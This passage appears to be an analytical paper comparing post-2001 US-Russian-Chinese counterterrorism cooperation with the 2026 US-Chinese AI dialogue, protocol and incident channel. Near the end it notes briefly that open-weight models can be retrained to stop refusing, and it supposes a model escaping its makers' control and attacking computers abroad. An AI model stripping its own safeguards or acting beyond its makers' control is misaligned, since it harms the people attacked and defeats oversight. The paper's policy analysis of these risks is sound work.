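The example fits the timing of Russian intelligence sharing, which Kolbe says fell sharply after the Taliban lost Kabul. It also suggests a less accusatory answer to the Russian complaint about a broken bargain. Washington made some concessions when Russian help was very valuable, but after Kabul fell it may have had less to gain from offering more. Putin had already given his most valuable help by then, so he was in a weak position to ask for more in return.

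### Nuclear terrorism

If terrorism brought little cooperation because it was too small a danger, a greater terrorist threat should have brought more. In Senate testimony six days before the September 11 attacks, the terrorism expert Frank Cilluffo warned that two simultaneous bombings on the scale of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, might overwhelm the American emergency system. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2001), experts most feared a "suitcase bomb" that terrorists had stolen from Russia or built with Russian nuclear material.

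Mueller and Stewart's estimates cannot establish how large the danger of nuclear terrorism was, because they are based on past deaths and no terrorist has ever set off a nuclear bomb. If such a bomb would kill 100,000 Americans and the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 a year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, or about 1 in 300,000 Americans, which is well above the limit for an acceptable risk. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected toll is 10 deaths a year, far below the limit. These figures are invented too, but nobody had reliable ones. Sandler noted in 2003 that many experts thought governments should worry more about conventional attacks.

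He also predicted that governments would form networks as close as the terrorists' only if terrorists used weapons of mass destruction. Otherwise, he expected only partial cooperation, such as sharing selected intelligence. This was a good forecast for the United States and Russia.

Nuclear cooperation also gives the view some support, since the United States and Russia launched the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism when their friendship was nearly over. But they cut back their work on securing nuclear material after 2014, although the material was no less dangerous. The larger danger seems to have prolonged cooperation but not protected it from the rivalry.

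Even a nuclear attack might not meet Waltz's standard. One bomb could kill more people than all the terrorists in Sandler's table did and still leave the United States with its army, its arsenal and most of its economy. The governments could have had very good reasons to prevent such an attack while continuing to treat each other as rivals.

### Actual or perceived size?

The American government acted in 2001 as if terrorism were a serious danger. Daalder and Lindsay (2001) wrote in *Nasty, Brutish and Long* that the Bush administration intended to make the war on terrorism the central organizing principle of its foreign and defense policies. Mueller and Stewart complain that many politicians and scholars called the threat existential.

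Governments act on what they believe, so the perceived size of the threat should matter more than its actual size when they decide whether to cooperate. Fear is also harmful in itself. Das and Roy Chowdhury (2008) count it as part of the damage from terrorism in *Deterrence, Preemption and Panic*, which models countries facing a common enemy. If fear is counted, a country with a low death rate from terrorism can still gain a lot from fighting terrorists.

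A jump in Americans' fear of terrorism explains the start of the cooperation better than the actual size of the danger does. By Mueller and Stewart's averages, the danger was small both before and after September 11, so its size cannot explain why Washington suddenly wanted Russian help.

Fear of terrorism is a weaker explanation for the decline. From the end of 2001 to 2015, about 40 percent of Americans consistently told pollsters they were afraid that they or a relative would become a victim of terrorism, while relations with Moscow went from friendship to sanctions. Public fear is only a rough guide to what officials think, but American leaders also continued to treat terrorism as a major threat. Russia's help against terrorism probably became less valuable after 2001, since its value depended on what Russia could still provide as well as on how frightened Americans were.

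Putin's reaction to the Beslan attack is even harder to explain by the size of the danger alone. The attack must have made terrorism look more dangerous to him, but it left him more suspicious of the United States.

In Washington, the belief that terrorism was a grave danger also became a reason to reject limits on American power. Bush cited terrorism when he withdrew from the ABM Treaty, and he used the danger of terrorists obtaining weapons of mass destruction to argue for invading Iraq. Moscow opposed both decisions. Terrorists may have been too weak to change relations between great powers directly, but in these two cases the American response to them added to the disputes between Washington and Moscow.

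## Testing the four explanations

The record raises two questions: why the three governments did so little for each other from the start, and why the wider friendship between Washington and Moscow, evident in 2002, had gone by 2007. An explanation can be right about one without explaining much about the other. For example, disagreement over who counted as a terrorist could have kept cooperation shallow for years without ending a friendship.

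The four explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Depth of cooperation | American-Russian friendship | China | A new terrorist group that threatens all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different enemies | Shallow from the first weeks, except where the same people threatened both sides | No clear expectation | Shallow | Close cooperation only if all three rank the group as a main enemy |
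| Broken bargain | Deeper at first, then shrinking as Washington fails to repay | Cools after the ABM announcement of December 2001 and NATO's invitations of November 2002 | Deeper than Russia's, if broken promises were what kept cooperation shallow | Little, unless Washington offers new concessions |
| Fear of regime change | Steady until late 2003, then falling | Cools between November 2003 and early 2005 | Cools at about the same time | Little, if fighting the group could help to bring down a friendly ruler |
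| Danger too small | Shallow throughout | Depends on power and rivalry, whatever terrorists do | Shallow | Shallow, unless the group is far more dangerous than al-Qaeda |

### Timing

The dates fit the broken-bargain view poorly. Bush and Putin signed their arms treaty, created the NATO-Russia Council and discussed a joint plan for the Pankisi Gorge in May and June 2002, about six months after Bush announced that the United States was leaving the ABM Treaty. Two days before the invasion of Iraq, Putin was still telling Bush how much he valued their personal relationship. The different-enemies view fits the dates better, because the two men were already arguing about Chechen fighters in October 2001, less than six weeks after the attacks.

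A defender of the broken-bargain view can reply that Putin was hiding his resentment. Polls can partly show whether the Russian public resented the same decisions. The Levada Center, an independent Moscow pollster, has asked Russians since 1990 whether their attitude to the United States is good or bad.

| Poll | What had just happened | Good (%) | Bad (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2001 | | 69 | 22 |
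| September 2001 | | 70 | 20 |
| January 2002 | Bush announced the ABM withdrawal | 68 | 20 |
| July 2002 | | 69 | 19 |
| April 2003 | The United States invaded Iraq | 27 | 66 |
| October 2003 | | 64 | 28 |
| April 2004 | Seven countries joined NATO | 53 | 36 |
| December 2004 | Ukrainians protested in the Orange Revolution | 58 | 34 |
| July 2005 | | 66 | 26 |
| February 2007 | Putin spoke in Munich | 45 | 45 |
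| September 2008 | Russia fought Georgia | 23 | 67 |

The end of the ABM Treaty made almost no difference. The worst result of 2002 was 48 percent in March, after Russian complaints about the judging at the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City and during a trade dispute over steel and chicken. The Iraq war caused a collapse in good opinions, but they had recovered by October 2003. The figure also fell from 65 to 53 percent between February and April 2004, around the time NATO took in its new members, but was back at 67 percent in August. It dropped by eight points during the Orange Revolution and recovered by the following summer.

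The lasting decline came later and more gradually. The share of respondents with a good opinion fell from 66 percent in July 2005 to 57 percent in January 2006 and 45 percent in February 2007. No revolution or single American decision accounts for this decline.

Public opinion polls are only indirect evidence about Putin. But Denis Volkov, a sociologist at the Levada Center, argues in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Evolution of Anti-Americanism in Russia* (2015) that the sudden swings in opinion follow Russian television. If he is right, the polls also roughly show what the Kremlin wanted Russians to hear, and for a long time it did not want them to hear much against the United States. This suggests that Putin chose not to make an issue of the ABM Treaty, whatever he felt about it.

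Volkov dates the "final rift" to 2003 and 2004, citing Iraq, the color revolutions and NATO's enlargement. That is too early for the public, since two-thirds of Russians still had a good opinion of the United States in July 2005. He also reports that only a fifth of Russians shared the elite's belief that the revolutions were a conspiracy against Russia. The elite may well have turned against Washington first, but if television leads opinion, the public would probably have followed sooner.

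Other polls show the same recovery after Iraq. In early 2004, 47 percent of Russians viewed the United States favorably, up 11 points in a year, according to Pew Research Center's *A Year After Iraq War*. By the summer of 2005, after the Orange Revolution, the figure was 52 percent (VOA 2005). (VOA dates the earlier low of 36 percent to 2002, but Pew's figures place it in 2003.) American opinion of Russia followed a similar pattern. The share of Americans with a favorable view of Russia was 66 percent in February 2002, 63 percent in early February 2003, 41 percent in mid-March and 59 percent a year later, according to Gallup figures in *Russia Through Americans' Eyes* (Kiefer 2004).

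### Did the attacks make Russians friendlier?

Polls differ on whether Russian opinion of the United States improved after September 11. On March 18, 2003, the Pew Research Center (2003) reported that it had taken a "dramatically positive turn" after the attacks but by then was worse than before them. Levada's figures show no such improvement. The share of Russians with a good opinion of the United States was 69 percent in May 2001 and 70 percent in September, then fell to 60 percent in October, when the bombing of Afghanistan began.

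The most likely reason for the difference is the starting point of the comparison. In May 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, only 32 percent of Russians had a good opinion of the United States. By July 2000 the figure was 69 percent. Anyone who compared 2002 with a survey from before that recovery would attribute to al-Qaeda's attacks a change that had mostly happened before them.

In a 2002 poll that Volkov cites, 51 percent of Russians named the joint fight against terrorism as the main thing bringing Russia and the United States closer. Asked what was driving the countries apart, 38 percent named American arrogance toward other people and 36 percent named American leaders' desire to expand their influence. So even in the best year of the relationship, Russians' older suspicion of the United States persisted alongside their belief in a common enemy.

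The polls from early 2004 are harder still on the common-enemy hypothesis. Gallup found that 82 percent of Americans considered international terrorism a critical threat, and only 18 percent said the same of Russia's military. Pew found that Russians supported the American-led war on terrorism by 73 percent to 20. Support was 63 percent in Britain, 55 percent in Germany and 50 percent in France. If agreement about the danger were enough, Russia should have been one of Washington's closest partners against terrorism. Yet Kolbe, the former CIA officer, puts France among the countries that shared vastly more intelligence than Russia did. (Some Russians probably had Chechens in mind when they answered, which would help the different-enemies view.)

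Votes in the UN General Assembly would measure the positions of governments rather than publics. The political scientists Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten use these votes to estimate each government's position yearly, with a method that separates changes in position from changes in what the Assembly votes on. Yearly estimates can show two governments' positions diverging, but they are too coarse to show why in this case, because the ABM announcement, NATO's invitations, the Iraq war and Georgia's revolution all fell within two years.

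### China as a comparison

Nobody can rerun 2001 without NATO's enlargement. *Evaluating NATO enlargement* (Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson 2020) quotes James Fearon's point that there are only two ways to test a cause without an experiment. One can imagine that the cause was absent, or look for a similar case in which it was actually absent.

NATO did not expand toward China, and Beijing had no bargain with Washington like Putin's. If broken promises kept counterterrorism cooperation shallow, China's cooperation should have been deeper than Russia's, but it was shallower. Although the end of the ABM Treaty did affect China, Beijing's level of cooperation did not change.

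Like Russia, China had its own list of terrorists and was a rival of the United States. Either fact could explain why cooperation was shallow in both cases, so the comparison supports both the different-enemies and small-danger views but doesn't distinguish between them.

Comparing Russia with China suggests a different explanation for the end of the friendship between Washington and Moscow. In 2007 American officials were complaining about Chinese weapons in Iran and Afghanistan, but China's president had made no speech like Putin's in Munich. The explanation for that speech must therefore be particular to Russia. The obvious candidate is that Russia had recently ruled the countries that were joining NATO or overthrowing their governments.

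China also poses a problem for Suslov's claim that Russia became tougher mainly because the balance of power shifted. China's power was growing too, but its leaders responded by avoiding a quarrel. More power can make a government bolder, but it doesn't determine which issues the government will be bold about. China's leaders had a reason to wait, since they thought the first two decades of the century favored them, while Putin may have been less confident that waiting would help Russia.

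The comparison has limits. It involves only two countries, and China had much less of a friendship to lose.

### A second trial against the Islamic State

From 2014 the three powers had another terrorist enemy, the Islamic State. It captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, that June, and in July its leader accused China, among other countries, of oppressing Muslims. In October 2015 a bomb destroyed a Russian airliner over Egypt, killing all 224 people aboard, and the Islamic State claimed responsibility. In November it announced that it had killed a Chinese hostage. In December a couple inspired by the group shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California.

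At the United Nations in September 2015, Putin called for a "broad anti-terrorist coalition". Pavel Baev, a Russia specialist in Oslo, writes for PONARS Eurasia that Putin wanted the coalition to form around Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, and knew it would not happen. The United States already led a coalition and wanted Assad to leave power. Russian aircraft began bombing Syria within days. They hit some Islamic State positions, but Russia's priority was to bomb the rebels fighting Assad's army.

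The next month the two militaries agreed on rules to keep their aircraft apart and set up a hotline. American officers call this "deconfliction", which means telling the other side enough to avoid an accident. The two militaries can do this without fighting the same enemy.

The United States and Russia came close to much deeper cooperation in 2016. In Geneva on September 9, Secretary of State John Kerry and Sergey Lavrov, by then Russia's foreign minister, announced a truce between Assad's forces and the rebels. If it held for seven days and aid got through, American and Russian officers would open a joint center to share intelligence on targets and coordinate strikes against the Islamic State and al-Qaeda's Syrian branch. By the measure of Downs and colleagues, this would have been very deep cooperation, because each military would have let the other influence whom it bombed. Pentagon officials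 were openly uneasy about the plan.

The truce began on September 12. On September 17, aircraft from the American-led coalition killed dozens of Syrian soldiers near the eastern city of Deir ez-Zor. Washington said it had mistaken them for the Islamic State. On September 19 the Syrian army declared the truce over, and that evening an attack destroyed an aid convoy near Aleppo. American officials blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The joint center never opened, and on October 3 the United States suspended its truce talks with Russia.

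After that the two countries mostly fought separate wars. Assad's forces took Aleppo in December 2016 with Russian support. The following year Russia, Turkey and Iran ran a peace process without Washington. They paid little attention to the Islamic State, Baev writes, and left the battles for Mosul and for Raqqa, the group's Syrian capital, to the American-led coalition. Lavrov accused the Americans of sparing al-Qaeda's Syrian branch to use it against Assad. In early 2018 Russian mercenaries and local fighters advanced on territory held by America's Syrian allies. American air strikes killed a "couple of hundred" Russians, according to US officials, but both governments played down the clash.

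Even deconfliction did not always work smoothly. According to RAND, the coalition said Russian officers had refused its request to strike Islamic State targets near an American garrison at al-Tanf. Baev thinks joint work against terrorist financing had become almost impossible because Western governments were investigating and sanctioning Russian money.

China stayed out of the American-led coalition and sent no forces to fight in Syria. In November 2015 it voted for a unanimous Security Council resolution urging states to act against the Islamic State. A year later it joined Russia in vetoing a resolution that called for a truce in Aleppo. The Uighur militants who worried Beijing most fought in Syria largely alongside al-Qaeda's allies, so the Islamic State was not China's main enemy there either.

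### What Syria says about the explanations

In a RAND commentary, Colin Clarke calls it a fallacy that Russia and the United States had a common enemy in Syria. He argues that Washington fought the Islamic State because it organized terrorism abroad, while Moscow fought it mainly because it was an enemy of Assad.

Different motives cannot be the whole reason. Russia also had its own motives for wanting the Taliban gone in 2001, and it still helped. The bigger problem in Syria was that the United States and Russia supported opposite sides, so when either weakened the Islamic State in a particular place, it could help the other's allies. All three powers could list the group as terrorists and still disagree about whether defeating it came first. Syria is good evidence for a more demanding version of the different-enemies view, in which cooperation requires the powers to agree on an enemy's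 priority as well as its identity.

Syria also gives some support to the regime-change view. Russia went to war to save a ruler from an uprising, and Baev counts "turning back the tide of color revolutions" among the aims of what Putin calls counterterrorism. According to Baev, the Kremlin treated the Arab uprisings of 2011 as a second wave of those revolutions. On this reading, the differences over whom to fight in Syria came partly from disagreement about which governments should survive.

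The most durable arrangement between the American and Russian militaries supports the small-danger view. It dealt with the risk that their aircraft would hit each other. Each side took the danger from the other great power seriously enough to keep a telephone line open, even when they could not agree on fighting terrorists.

Syria hardly tests the broken-bargain view, because U.S.-Russian relations were already very bad after Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. This also makes Syria a weaker test of the other explanations. The Islamic State did not repair the relationship, but a common enemy is less likely to repair a bad relationship than to deepen a good one.

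### Relations without NATO enlargement

The other method is to ask what would have happened without the cause. Goldgeier and Shifrinson edited a set of studies that did this for NATO's enlargement. They conclude that enlargement "did not uniquely cause" Russia's opposition to the West, but that NATO's central place in European security after the Cold War and Washington's growing ambivalence toward Russian concerns about further enlargement "certainly contributed" to the downturn. They agree on how to judge the policy but not on its merits, because they assign different probabilities to what would have happened otherwise and care about different outcomes.

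Kimberly Marten, one of their contributors, gives enlargement the smallest role. In *NATO enlargement*, she calls Russia's unhappiness "overdetermined", meaning that other causes were enough to produce it. These included NATO's bombing of Serb forces in 1995 and of Serbia itself in 1999, the US invasion of Iraq, and Western governments' support for the color revolutions. She finds no evidence that avoiding, delaying or altering enlargement, with everything else unchanged, could have reconciled Russia to American dominance. She makes a possible exception for Romania and Bulgaria, because Russia has long worried about its access to the Black Sea.

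Marten considers only the alternatives to enlargement that she thinks were realistic. She rules out admitting Russia to NATO because the allies would not have given an unstable government a veto over their use of force. The serious alternative was the Partnership for Peace, a program of joint training and peacekeeping that Pentagon officials hoped would delay enlargement. Supporters of enlargement in the White House had won by late 1994. Had they lost, she argues, Western air strikes without Russia's consent would still have damaged relations. She thinks enlargement hurt mainly as a sign of Russia's lost status, and points out that Russia sharply reduced its forces in the districts facing NATO between 2000 and 2010, which a government expecting an attack would hardly have done.

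Marten's argument rebuts the claim that enlargement alone ruined relations better than it shows that enlargement did not matter. Russia could have stayed on tolerable terms with Washington without accepting American dominance, as China did for years. The Harriman Institute's *Kimberly Marten on NATO Enlargement and Russia in International Politics* (2022) reports her view that nationalists and Putin's government magnified the reaction for domestic purposes. But each new round of enlargement provoked a reaction that they could magnify.

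Later writing has become more polarized. Goldgeier (2023), in *No Choice but Containment*, blames imperialism in the Kremlin. Goldgeier and Taylor (2026) accept that enlargement contributed to the deterioration, but largely because Russian imperialists "never fully accepted Eastern Europe's sovereignty" and rejected Ukraine's entirely. An article from the Cato Institute argues that Washington bypassed Russia's main interests and offered it lesser concessions instead, which made a rupture likely once Russia's economy recovered. The two sides disagree more about who was to blame than about what happened. In both accounts, Russia wanted a say over its neighbors that Washington would not give it.

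The studies deal mostly with decisions made in the 1990s, but NATO's invitations in November 2002 are more relevant to the broken-bargain view. If NATO had put them off, probably little would have changed, at least at first, since Putin had not asked Bush for a delay. A refusal in 2008 to promise membership to Ukraine and Georgia would have mattered more to him, but by then the friendship was already over.

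None of this shows that a smaller NATO would have produced deeper counterterrorism cooperation. A smaller alliance would not have given Russia better sources on bin Laden or made the CIA more willing to help in Chechnya.

### Which explanation does best?

The different-enemies view best explains why cooperation was shallow from the start. Cooperation was closest in Afghanistan in late 2001, when the same camps and government threatened both the United States and Russia, and intelligence sharing fell after the Taliban lost Kabul. The size of the danger doesn't explain this pattern, because Russia's worst terrorist attack of those years, at Beslan in 2004, didn't lead to closer cooperation.

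How much a government shared depended on how far its list of wanted people overlapped with Washington's. The Egyptian and Libyan governments also called their own enemies terrorists, yet Kolbe says that both shared far more with Washington than Russia did. Egyptians and Libyans were prominent in al-Qaeda, whose second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, was Egyptian, and the two governments had files on the people the Americans were looking for.

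The small-danger view also explains why Washington, Moscow and Beijing did not do more against each other's enemies. They could have traded such help, as allies do, but that meant sharing secrets with rivals and admitting foreign troops. The danger from terrorists was seldom large enough to justify this.

The reason the friendship ended is less certain. The broken-bargain view explains most of Putin's complaints in 2007 and 2008, but it does not explain well why he was restrained in 2002 or why Russian opinion recovered after every American decision until 2006. The regime-change view fits the leaders' behavior better. Putin expressed his suspicion of Washington much more openly in the months between Beslan and the Orange Revolution. But he and Bush were still trying to contain the problem in September 2005, when they agreed to hold a dialogue about the former Soviet states.

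The regime-change view therefore does somewhat better, provided that Russia mainly feared losing influence over its neighbors. That reading also fits the comparison with China and Marten's observation, as Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson summarize it, that the two sides had incompatible ideas about the former Soviet states outside the Baltics. Washington thought those countries could choose their own futures, and Moscow thought they belonged in its sphere of influence. The shared threat from al-Qaeda could not settle that disagreement, which had other causes.

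### Records that could settle the rest

Several kinds of records could change these judgments:

- Notes of what Putin told his own officials in December 2001. If he described the ABM withdrawal as a betrayal, his calm in public was an act and the broken-bargain view becomes much stronger.
- Russian intelligence reports from the winter of 2004–05. Reports that dwelt on protest in Moscow would point to fear for the regime, while reports on Ukraine's alliances would point to influence.
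- American and Russian logs of intelligence requests, with the reasons for each refusal. "We have nothing on him" would support the different-enemies view, and "we can't trust them with this" would support the view that rivalry outweighed the danger.
- Chinese leaders' discussions of American requests, or of why Washington made so few.

The American records are the easiest to get, but getting them is still slow. In June 2024 the George W. Bush Library estimated that reviewing the Bush-Putin conversations for release might take about 12 years. The National Security Archive's researcher had drawn up the list of conversations to request partly from summaries on the Kremlin's website. The Archive sued that November and had transcripts 13 months later, but a similar lawsuit is unlikely to open the Kremlin's files.

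## The American-Chinese talks on AI and non-state actors

American and Chinese experts were discussing the dangers of AI years before their governments began calling it a shared problem in May 2026. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. It is a "Track II" dialogue, meaning the participants do not speak for their governments.

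Four participants wrote essays on whether the two countries could work together to stop non-state actors from misusing AI. Chan made the proposals in *AI risks from non-state actors*, and one American and two Chinese colleagues responded. The non-state actors they discuss include terrorist networks, criminal groups and lone individuals, a much larger and vaguer enemy than al-Qaeda.

Chan writes that anyone with several hundred dollars can use AI models that program better than all but the best humans. Attackers could have hundreds or thousands of AI agents simultaneously search a bank or power company for weaknesses. He is particularly concerned about biological weapons, because a model without safeguards could guide people with little training through obtaining the materials and making a pathogen.

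He suggests that the two governments:

- agree on common safety guidelines for AI models, so that attackers cannot simply switch to the less restricted country's models, a problem he calls "safety arbitrage";
- share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, including examples of what they asked for;
- set up emergency channels, in case a group attacks one country and makes the attack appear to come from the other.

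Chan cites earlier cooperation against terrorism, cybercrime and drugs as a precedent, "albeit to a limited degree". Kan's reports to Congress support that qualification for terrorism.

The responses differ on how much a common danger can achieve. Zheng Lefeng thinks cooperation is feasible because the two countries would be restricting third parties rather than each other's AI. He also hopes it would make the wider relationship more stable and predictable, which is close to the common-enemy hypothesis. Michael O'Hanlon, of Brookings, supports Chan's ideas but doubts they will be enough unless the major powers act "with shared purpose". He ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for living together. In his view, the powers must settle their rivalry, or at least its most dangerous part, before they can deal with the common danger.

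### From a protocol to a dialogue

The American and Chinese governments held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. It produced nothing of substance, which Zheng attributes to different views of the threat, different policies and the change of government in Washington. Later that year, in Lima, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

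Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in Beijing in May 2026. On May 14, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a protocol to keep powerful AI models from non-state actors. China confirmed on May 19 that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI.

Bessent continued to treat China as the main danger. In June he said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to Seth (2026) in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. About two weeks after that report, Bessent discussed AI in New York with China's vice premier, He Lifeng.

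That conversation took place during the eighth round of the two countries' trade talks. CCTV reported that Bessent and He led it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the countries' first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism and listed several points of agreement on trade, but gave no results from the AI dialogue. Because the same officials handle both subjects, they could more easily exchange a concession on one for help on the other, but a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks.

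Xi then came to Washington for a three-day summit. Both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, reported no major breakthroughs.

The two announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were nearly identical. The White House wrote of "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November", while Beijing wrote "AI" and "in November". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but China's statement did not use it.

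The quoted passages mention risks, benefits and incidents, but not non-state actors, who had been the reason for Bessent's protocol in May.

### What happened in November

On October 8, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news service.

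Bessent was more forthcoming in a speech in New York on November 10. He said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives his account of the trip but does not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue or an exchange of testing methods. It is therefore uncertain whether officials held the exchange due that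 month or, if they did, what it produced.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, while Bessent's account is more specific. It is hard to see what such guardrails would be, since Trump spoke against global AI rules in Shenzhen the same day.

### How deep are the agreements?

The dialogue requires little of either government beyond what it would have done anyway, since the two had already held one in 2024 and can end this one at any time.

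It is unclear how much the military agreement requires, because Bessent described it in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Taken literally, that would be a demanding commitment. A warship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and both navies would have to wait for a person even when waiting made the ship easier to hit. Bessent also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which is a much weaker promise because few leaders would want a machine to start a war for them.

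Xi called in Shenzhen for keeping AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. The pledge covers more than the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons, which Zheng calls "largely symbolic" even though he favors cooperation.

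The incident channel could become the deepest of the three. Bessent said that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If an American company lost control of a model that then attacked computers abroad, telling Beijing quickly would help the Chinese protect themselves, but it would also show a rival what the model could do and how the company had failed. Washington would be reluctant to send that warning without some arrangement in place.

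For now, a government could probably stay silent about an incident without breaking any promise. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side would report. Neither government has said publicly who will staff it or what should happen after an alert. Such channels, like the line American and Russian officers kept open over Syria, take little effort to maintain and can prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but they don't require either side to give up anything it wants.

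The protocol announced in May might have involved deeper cooperation, because keeping AI models from terrorists and criminals means restricting the companies that make them. Neither government has publicly accepted an obligation to the other to impose such restrictions.

### Talking from the lead

Bessent has said that the talks were possible because the United States leads in AI. This makes some sense, because a government that is ahead can discuss safety with less fear that caution will let its rival overtake it, and one that is behind may join in to learn something.

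But if the lead makes talks possible, Washington has a reason to protect it, and one way is to hold Chinese companies back. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centers outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said afterward that Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, was still the best that China could buy, and only with a license.

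Washington had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about the agreement on November 16, Mao said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles, Zeng (2026) reported for the China News Service. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi held hands and briefly hugged in Shenzhen but left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

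The chip restrictions break no promise, since neither government agreed to stop competing. Bessent argued that human control of weapons had "nothing to do with competition", and he may be right about that. Cooperation and competition are harder to separate when dealing with non-state actors. In the same November interview, he said the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese AI models that attackers were using in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their technological lead. In May he had proposed working with China to deal with such attackers.

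### What a serious agreement would cost

The main obstacle, as Bessent's complaint suggests, is that China publishes the strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

A company that keeps its model closed runs it on computers it controls, so it can see what users ask for, refuse dangerous requests, block accounts and report suspicious customers. If it releases the model's weights, it can do none of this for copies that people run elsewhere, and it cannot recall those copies if it later discovers a danger. A user with some skill can also retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing requests.

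Open-weight models therefore undermine two of Chan's three proposals. Common guidelines on what a model may help with would do little good if users could train the safeguards away. The governments could not share information about misuse on a private computer, because only the user would see it. The emergency channel would still work, but mostly after an attack had begun.

Suppose that American companies managed to keep a new closed model completely out of terrorists' hands. By Raschka's figure, the terrorists could download a Chinese model of similar overall ability about three months later. The delay would be useful, because banks and software companies could use the closed model in the meantime to find and repair weaknesses. But a protocol that left out open-weight models would buy only that delay. (The gap may be longer for particular skills, and large models need expensive hardware,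 though a criminal group could rent it.)

To do more, Beijing would have to stop Chinese companies from publishing their most capable models, or at least those that could help to make a pathogen or attack a power grid. That would be a major concession, because publishing models wins Chinese companies users and influence abroad. It probably also helps them cope with the chip restrictions, since other people run the models on their own hardware. Qi Haotian, the second Chinese respondent to Chan, supports safeguards against chemical and biological misuse but warns that "broad limitations on capability diffusion" would hurt developing countries. A ban on publishing advanced models would be hard to reconcile with that position.

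Both sides might accept a narrower rule. Companies could leave the most dangerous biological and hacking material out of a model's training data, and outside experts could test the model before publication. Leaving material out is harder to reverse than a trained refusal. It would also make the model less useful to hospitals and security firms, which need much of the same knowledge.

The United States would also have to make concessions. American companies publish open-weight models too, and Beijing would hardly accept a rule that applied only to Chinese companies, so Washington would have to impose the same limits at home. China would probably also want something in return, most obviously better access to chips. Granting that access would reduce the American lead that, in Bessent's view, makes talks possible.

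O'Hanlon points out that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because computers lack the large, distinctive sites that inspectors look for. A limit on publishing models would avoid some of this difficulty, since each government could see what the other country's companies had released. But governments might not see models that someone stole or passed on in secret, and the limit would not bind companies in other countries. Zheng similarly considers American-Chinese cooperation necessary but not sufficient, and wants it to grow into a wider agreement through the United Nations.

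### Supporters and skeptics

The Chinese government publicly favors cooperation on AI safety more than the American government does. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global regulation. According to Xinhua, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in September that the AI dialogue would help build a stable relationship with the United States and that the United Nations should be central to governing AI.

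This support has required Beijing to give up little so far, because the published agreements do not limit what its companies may release. China also has an interest in rules that would slow the leading country in AI. Xi may still be sincere, but an American skeptic could reasonably ask whether he would accept a rule that applied to Chinese open-weight models.

Trump is the most important skeptic in Washington. In September he agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In his November speech, Bessent said the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences, but also spoke of areas where "common purpose must prevail over competing interests".

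Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees more value in the September agreements. He told the Associated Press that working-level talks and crisis channels could make the stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized". He has a point, since officials who already know each other can act faster in an emergency, even when their presidents are on bad terms. But his argument is about managing the rivalry safely, and it would apply even if terrorists never used AI.

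Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expects that meeting to settle the planned tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, and does not mention AI among the unresolved issues.

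## What the comparison with terrorism shows about AI

A shared AI danger can mean either of two problems. The protocol Bessent announced in May 2026 concerned terrorists and criminals using a working AI system to do harm. The September incident channel could also carry warnings about a system that its makers no longer control.

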